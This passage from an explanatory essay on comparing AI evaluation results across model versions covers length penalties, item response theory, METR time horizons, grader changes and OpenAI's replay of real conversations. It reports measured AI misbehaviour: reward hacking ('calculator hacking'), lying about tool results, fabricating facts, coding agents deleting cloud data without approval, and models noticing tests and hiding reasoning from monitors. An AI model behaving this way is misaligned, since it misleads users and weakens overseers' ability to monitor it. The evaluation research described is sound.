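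OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. This is better evidence than comparing wordy models with terse ones, because a model that writes more may also know more. But the adjustment is linear, and GPT-5.1's average answer is more than twice the standard length. If extra text earns fewer points in an answer that is already long, the formula subtracts too many points from GPT-5.1. The penalty must also be estimated separately for each test. It is 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus.

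Whether to adjust scores for answer length is debatable. The model determines how long its answer is, so length is a mediator of the model's effect on the score, and adjusting for it would normally be a mistake. OpenAI argues for adjusting because the score is flawed. Longer answers can raise it without being safer or more useful, and unnecessary length makes an answer worse for patients and clinicians.

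OpenAI also acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information. But its penalty removes the whole average gain from length, including any gain from facts that a patient needed. If half of that gain came from valuable information, the penalty should be about 1.5 points per 500 characters. GPT-5 would then still beat GPT-5.1, by 60.4 to 57.6, but Astra and GPT-5.5 would be almost level at about 57.5.

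The adjusted score is better for judging whether a new model has more medical knowledge than the last. A clinic that shows patients the model's answers unedited also needs the raw score, and has to judge how much its patients are willing to read. The choice of score matters less on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now considers more informative for its strongest models, because both scores rose by similar amounts. From GPT-5 to Astra, the raw score rose from 51.0 to 68.2 and the adjusted score from 46.2 to 64.7.

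LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, had a similar problem with voters who favoured long and heavily formatted answers. It ranks models by fitting a logistic regression to the votes. In August 2024 it introduced "style control", which adds terms for length and for the use of headings, bold text and lists:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) + similar terms for formatting

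The regression estimates γ, the effect of length, from the same votes it uses to estimate the models' strengths. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. With style controlled, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Unlike OpenAI, LMArena did not vary answer length experimentally. A model may write more on some prompts because it has more to say, so γ probably includes some of the voters' preference for substance.

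### Linking tests that different models took

LMArena estimates a model's strength from the opponents it beats. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works in much the same way with questions in place of opponents. A common version uses this logistic formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the chance of success rises as θ increases relative to b. When θ equals b, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If α is 1, the chance of success is 73 percent when θ is one unit above b and 88 percent when it is two units above.

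The method estimates difficulty from the results, so nobody has to sort the questions into easy and hard. It can also compare models that took different tests, provided that something links the tests. The link can be a set of questions that appear on both, or one or more models that took both. In this invented example, the link is a single model:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | not run |
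| Linking model | 95% | 27% |
| Newer model | not run | 62% |

The newer model scored lower than the older one, but on a harder test. We can estimate how much harder by treating each test as one question with α = 1 and setting the old test's difficulty to 0. The older model's 73 percent then corresponds to an ability of 1.0, and the linking model's 95 percent to 2.9. Since the linking model got only 27 percent on the new test, that test's difficulty must be one unit above the linking model's ability, at 3.9. The newer model got 62 percent on the new test, which puts its ability half a unit above that difficulty, at 4.4. We would expect the newer model to score about 99 percent on the old test, and the older model about 5 percent on the new one.

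This link is fragile because a small change in a score near 100 percent implies a large change in ability. If the linking model had scored 97 percent on the old test instead of 95, the estimated gap between the older and newer models would have grown from 3.4 to 4.0 units. A link based on shared questions will exaggerate progress if those questions have leaked into training data, because newer models will score higher on them than their estimated difficulty implies.

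Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used shared models to link 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their formula treats a whole benchmark as one question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)))

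Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Since the formula contains no dates, the steady rise comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress. Ho and colleagues also found signs that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That evidence is weak because the increase fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold, and the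 same procedure wrongly detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

The method assumes that a single number can describe all of a model's abilities. This works reasonably well on most benchmarks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A developer choosing a model for one kind of work would therefore learn more from the relevant benchmark than from the overall figure.

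The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions were often unavailable. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far.

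The size of a unit depends on the assumed logistic curve, so the order of two models is more certain than the distance between them. A model's position on the scale also doesn't show whether it is good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI, the research organization where several of the paper's contributors work, publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

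### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit of difficulty, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures:

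probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human working time, β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

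Suppose an old agent has a horizon of 2 hours and its successor one of 12 hours, both with a β of 0.6. The formula gives these success rates:

| | 1-hour tasks | 12-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60% | 25% |
| New agent | 82% | 50% |

If people gave the old agent 1-hour tasks and the new agent 12-hour tasks, the failure rate would rise from 40 to 50 percent, even though the new agent is better at both. The curve lets readers compare the agents at any common length. It also shows that the new agent is far from reliable at its 12-hour horizon, since it reaches an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

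A model's 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length is an average over tasks that can have very different success rates. GPT-5 was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of the outcomes evidently depend on something other than task length.

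### How firm the time horizons are

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had only estimated how long many of those would take people. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

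A March research note (METR, 2026) shows how much Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon depended on the analysis. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The logistic curve makes failures on very easy tasks extremely unlikely, so even a few of them flatten the fitted curve and raise the estimate at the long end. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. Using only the tasks that METR had kept private, the horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five public tasks about optimizing AI systems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five tasks.

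Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR estimated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how this kind of uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out when models are compared.

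Changing the tasks can affect some models differently from others. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger task set and new testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The models had not changed, so someone who compared GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would count some of the effect of the new method as progress.

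Equal ratios of human time may not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than their baseline, a version of METR's logistic method.

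METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), includes much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

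Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that many people share METR's chart, often suggesting that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart would support that conclusion only if METR's tasks were like knowledge workers' jobs. The tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can usually score the result, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months.

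METR agrees with much of this criticism. It says on its time horizons page that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a job, or even do a day of an experienced employee's work. The human times come from people new to the task, so they are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR does defend the trend, as it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

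The November update also includes some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the critics' claim that a horizon for checkable tasks reveals little about other work. They do not show that progress on judgement is slow, because that would require comparing several generations of models on the same tasks.

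### One model in two setups

An AI model's test score can depend on its setup, the software that provides its instructions, tools and memory and limits how long it can work. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. Those figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, and are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. Astra is almost 9 points behind Fable when both use the standard setup, but would appear 21 points ahead if its score with the adapted setup were compared with Fable's standard score.

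A standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, although it may suit some models better than others. An adapted setup shows what a model can do with software designed around it, which is closer to how a company would use it. To compare models that way, testers need to put similar effort into adapting the setup for each one. METR tries to do this by using a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable setup for each model before the main test.

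The setup can also change how large an improvement looks. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how often models caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorized payment, in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for the user's approval.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
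| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra's rate is 82 percent lower than Sol's without the policy and 63 percent lower with it. Users get the policy by default, so the 63 percent reduction is closer to what they would experience. Luna and Sol also switch ranks when the policy is added, though the differences between them are small.

### Graders, policies and datasets

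OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. A new policy changes which answers count as failures, and a new dataset changes the task mix. A new grader, usually another AI model, can catch more or fewer failures.

Suppose 10 percent of an old model's answers are unsafe and the grader catches 70 percent of them, for a recorded failure rate of 7.0 percent. 8 percent of the new model's answers are unsafe, but a stricter grader catches 95 percent of them, for a recorded rate of 7.6 percent, so the safer model appears slightly worse. Running the old model again with the new grader would give 9.5 percent and show that the new model is safer.

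Graders can also count acceptable answers as failures. In the GPT-5.5 card, the share of acceptable responses to prompts involving hate was 86.8 percent, down from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score was due to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit these translations, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become more hateful.

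Rerunning the old models is the simplest way to keep scores comparable, because the same policy, prompts and grader then apply to every model. OpenAI did this when it adopted a new implementation of HealthBench for the GPT-5.5 card. It also ran Astra on revised versions of its alignment tests after the model's release. A rerun still has to use the right settings. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

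### When the old model cannot run again

Once a developer has retired a model, nobody can rerun a test on it unless the weights are public or someone has kept a copy. A model may also have changed since its release while keeping its name, in which case a rerun measures the current version rather than the one people used at the time. Reruns can also be expensive and slow, particularly for agents. METR's time-horizon test takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks for each model.

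If the retired model's answers were saved, a new grader can mark them again. This corrects for changes in policy and grading, but not for new prompts or a new setup. For those, an analyst can use a linking model, which took both versions of the test, and assume that the change would have shifted the retired model's log-odds of failure by as much as it shifted the linking model's.

OpenAI's workplace test offers a way to check that assumption. The confirmation policy lowered Sol's rate from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, a fall of 0.98 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.98 from the log-odds of each of the other models gives a prediction of its rate with the policy:

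| | Without the policy | Predicted with the policy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The prediction is close for Terra and fairly close for Luna, both from the same generation as Sol. For Astra, it is less than half the actual rate. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the written policy may have had less to correct. A linking model is more reliable when it comes from the same generation as the retired model, so a developer can run each new version of a test on at least one model from a generation before retiring the whole generation.

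## The same real conversations replayed through successive models

Rerunning an old model on a new test gives both models the same prompts, but test prompts are rarely a fair sample of what people ask. A developer can instead draw a random sample of its users' conversations and have the new model write the next reply in each. OpenAI now does this before some releases and calls it Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and tests it on releases in the GPT-5 series.

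### Each conversation as its own stratum

OpenAI starts from recent conversations with a deployed model, Y, and uses them to forecast how a candidate model, X, will behave. There are five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from Y's conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
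3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of categories and the instructions for the grader, which is another AI model, and measure how often each category occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to X's real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X replying to prefixes from model Y's conversations, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 replying to GPT-5.2's users. With N prefixes, the estimated rate for a category is

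rate(X → Y) = (number of X's N replies that the grader flags) / N

Replaying conversations is direct standardization, with the old model's traffic as the standard mix and each conversation as its own stratum. Normally, most strata this narrow would have data from only one model. Here the developer chooses which model answers each prompt, so X answers every prompt that Y answered and overlap is complete. Because each stratum contains only one conversation, difficulty can't vary within it. And because the developer samples conversations without regard to how well Y replied, the prompts don't over-represent Y's failures, as a test built from flagged conversations would.

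Real conversations also give a model few clues that it is being tested, which matters if models behave better in tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

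The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

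The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. In one, they assumed that every rate would match the previous model's. In the other, they took the new model's score on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which they call Challenging Prompts, and converted it into a real-world rate using the scores and rates of earlier models.

The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The error is the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low.

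| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation did best at predicting lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. It correctly predicted that the rate would triple. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold over all the releases.

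The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine categories of disallowed content over three successive releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54 percent). Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

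Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, and they account for much of the gap between the simulation and the benchmark. No model gave an unsafe reply to the benchmark's extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change, which counted as a miss each time. The simulation was right all three times, but judging by the rates and sample sizes, its predictions were based on only about one to three flagged replies per model. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

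### Predicting no change

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

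The registered test found no evidence that the simulation was better than that simple forecast (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the actual number of cases was under each forecast, so common categories affect it most. The simulation scored much better than the simple forecast on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more than that gain on fabricated facts. Leaving out only the fabricated facts category would have given the simulation the better average, so the test is weak evidence either way.

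Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It had the smaller error in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a forecast of no change is by definition at least 1.5-fold wrong in all 11, so choosing those categories puts it at the same kind of disadvantage as a model tested only on its own failures. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change.

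The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with closer forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the benchmark's forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the benchmark look better.

### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI regards this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

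The simulation predicted that the habit would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4. The actual rate more than tripled, to 35.2.

Replay had done better at detecting calculator hacking in the first place. When the researchers ran GPT-5.1 on GPT-5's conversations, their automated search for new misbehaviour found it, although GPT-5 had not shown it. The same search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. With 700,000 conversations, the search should have caught any new misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming it never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for that assumption is that the search found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

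### How much the conversations changed

A forecast made this way can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release. With rate(5.4) for the rate in real use, the error splits into two factors:

rate(5.4 → 5.2) / rate(5.4) = [rate(5.4 → 5.2) / rate(5.4 → 5.4)] × [rate(5.4 → 5.4) / rate(5.4)]

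The first bracket compares different conversations using the same model and test environment. The second compares simulation with real use, keeping the model and the source of the conversations the same. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

The unrealistic environment contributed more to the error, especially in the categories with the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment alone must therefore have made the forecast at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

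The 2.5-fold figure also directly measures how much a change in conversations can alter a single model's error rate between two releases. The invented example of two model generations was therefore plausible, since its harder workload raised the old model's error rate by a similar amount, 3.1-fold. A shift of this size is large compared with most differences between the models. Nine of the 20 real rates changed by less than 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so a much smaller shift in conversations could reverse those comparisons.

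The shift reflects both changes in what people ask for and how the models behaved earlier in the conversation. Prefixes from GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's traffic each contain that model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. For example, if GPT-5.4 tends to draw people into longer personal conversations, the first bracket includes that effect too.

The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, so differences between them can reflect time as well as the model. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in rates within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile the order reversed, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model. For a typical category, though, someone comparing crude rates before and after a release could easily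 mistake ordinary drift for the effect of the release.

The researchers caution that OpenAI also updated the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during each deployment, so some of the variation may not come from users. Chance must also contribute, because 200,000 conversations over GPT-5.2's seven weeks is about 27,000 a week, and a category with 5 cases per 100,000 would have one or two cases in a typical week. Williams and colleagues advise sampling from the most recent traffic, which they had not done.

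### Comparing one simulation with another

OpenAI has used replay in several system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it ran the new model on GPT-5.4's conversations but called the method experimental, because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic did not reproduce its real rates. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that part of this difference came from removing personal details from the conversations, which may have led the grader to flag legitimate replies, and more often for one model than for the other.

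OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a better comparison. It sets the simulated rate for GPT-5.6 Sol against a simulated rate for GPT-5.5, both on GPT-5.5's conversations:

predicted change = rate(5.6 Sol → 5.5) / rate(5.5 → 5.5)

If the environment makes both rates 30 percent too low, the ratio is still correct. But an error that affects only one model, such as a broken tool that only the newer model tries to use, distorts the ratio.

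For disallowed content, GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2, and OpenAI judged most of that difference to be noise. For deception and other misaligned behaviour, the median factor was 1.5, and several of the errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content 40 percent more often than GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. It expected unsafe replies about mental health to fall by about 40 percent, misrepresentation of completed work by about 30 percent, and concealed uncertainty by 10 percent.

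These four changes passed a significance test at the 10 percent level, without a correction for the number of categories tested. Up to one in ten categories with no real change could pass the test by chance, so one or two of the predicted changes may not be real.

OpenAI had also planned to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release, but decided it could not do so fairly because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Keeping an unchanged copy of the old procedure would avoid this problem.

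### Coding tasks

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent edits files and calls outside services, and what it does next depends on the response. OpenAI cannot restore every system to its earlier state, and running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the damage that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To test its realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance.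 These tests used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

OpenAI has run this kind of replay on several new models, comparing each with a model from the previous generation. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, for instance by treating existing work as its own or making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor. Severe misbehaviour was more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines severe misbehaviour as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. This is good evidence that replay works for agents, because it predicted a change that real use confirmed.

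GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol reversed the trend. The table gives OpenAI's counts of tasks flagged for severe misbehaviour. The ratios and their 95 percent intervals are calculated from the two counts in each row using the standard rate ratio formula.

| New model | Tasks | Flags, new model | Flags, GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 73 | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 66 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.94) |

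Both models improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but how much is uncertain because so few tasks led to severe misbehaviour. Milder flags also became less common, falling from 19.5 to 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often. We can't tell from the table whether Astra is better than GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 and OpenAI has changed its monitor and categories between cards. To find out, OpenAI would have to replay the same tasks through all three models.

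Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6 percent of the time, so they were not quite indistinguishable from real ones. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

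OpenAI's monitor judges misbehaviour largely from a model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. If the monitor caught Astra's severe actions less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, the two models could be taking such actions equally often. A detection gap that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI found could usually be recognized without the reasoning. It is more plausible for deception, because an honest mistake and a deliberate lie can look the same without the reasoning.

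### A public standard mix

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with each model's real rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9 percent of the time, slightly better than chance.

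WildChat can still reveal faults peculiar to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, although those conversations were originally with much older models. When they graded the replies without the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, the average error in estimating rates of misaligned behaviour grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning shows what the model doubted.

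The results were much worse in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in other categories. That figure probably uses a different measure from their 3.6-fold average, because the two are hard to reconcile when these six make up most of the misalignment categories. The results were weaker in these categories because the sampled conversations are mostly short. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting.

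A public set of prompts also allows comparisons between companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to the same 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

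The agreement is surprising because ordinary chats contain few high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty, in which case neither ranking is strong evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that the judge, GPT-5.4, may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

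### Errors by the grader

Checking forecasts against real use does not reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader marks both. A forecast can match the recorded rate exactly even when both are wrong.

When misbehaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can hide most of an improvement. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 4 of every 100,000 replies and a new one in 2, and the grader also flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 from each. The recorded rates are 14 and 12 per 100,000, so misbehaviour has halved but appears to have fallen by only 14 percent. One remedy is for people to review all the flagged replies, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

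### Conversations missing from the sample

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The error rates therefore describe only a large part of ChatGPT use, and they might not change even if a model became worse at reading long documents.

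The method also replays only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show whether a new model might steer a conversation somewhere its predecessor would not have. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The comparison of GPT-5.4 on old and new conversations also limits how much this can have mattered for that release, since the prefixes from the new conversations already contained GPT-5.4's earlier replies.

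Very rare failures may not appear in a sample at all. OpenAI does not expect its samples to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for this with the same inverse weighting that makes a test built from past failures fair. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a particular prompt when it almost always gives a safe one. It uses importance sampling, which draws rare outcomes more often than they would occur and then weights them down.

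Reweighting cannot add tasks that people bring only to a stronger model, like the overnight projects in the example of two model generations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. After release, a developer can partly fill this gap by replaying the new model's conversations through the old model, if the old model still runs. The old model's errors on those conversations give the expected number of errors for indirect standardization.

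## Live usage, where people and tasks change with the model

Replaying old conversations holds the prompts fixed while the model changes. In live use, people choose what to ask, and they or the product's software choose which model replies. Many of the same circumstances affect both the choice of model and the chance of an error. Live error rates include new kinds of task that a replay leaves out, but the difference between two live rates reflects the users, their tasks and the date as well as the models.

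### A causal diagram in words

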